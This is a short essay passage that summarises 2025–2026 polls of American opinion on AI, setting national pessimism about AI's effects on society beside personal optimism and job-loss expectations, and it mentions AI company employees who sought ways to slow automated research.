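Many Americans seem to feel something like this. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll in which 51% were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic. A few weeks later, the same pollsters asked 1,604 adult citizens how AI would affect their own lives, and the largest group, 28%, expected a somewhat positive effect (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*). In April 2025, the Quinnipiac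 University Poll found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses but that workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear. Some of those workers are probably underestimating their own risk. The AI company employees who asked in July for ways to slow automated research may have had better grounds for the same mixture of hope and worry, since many of them presumably stood to profit from the work that worried them.
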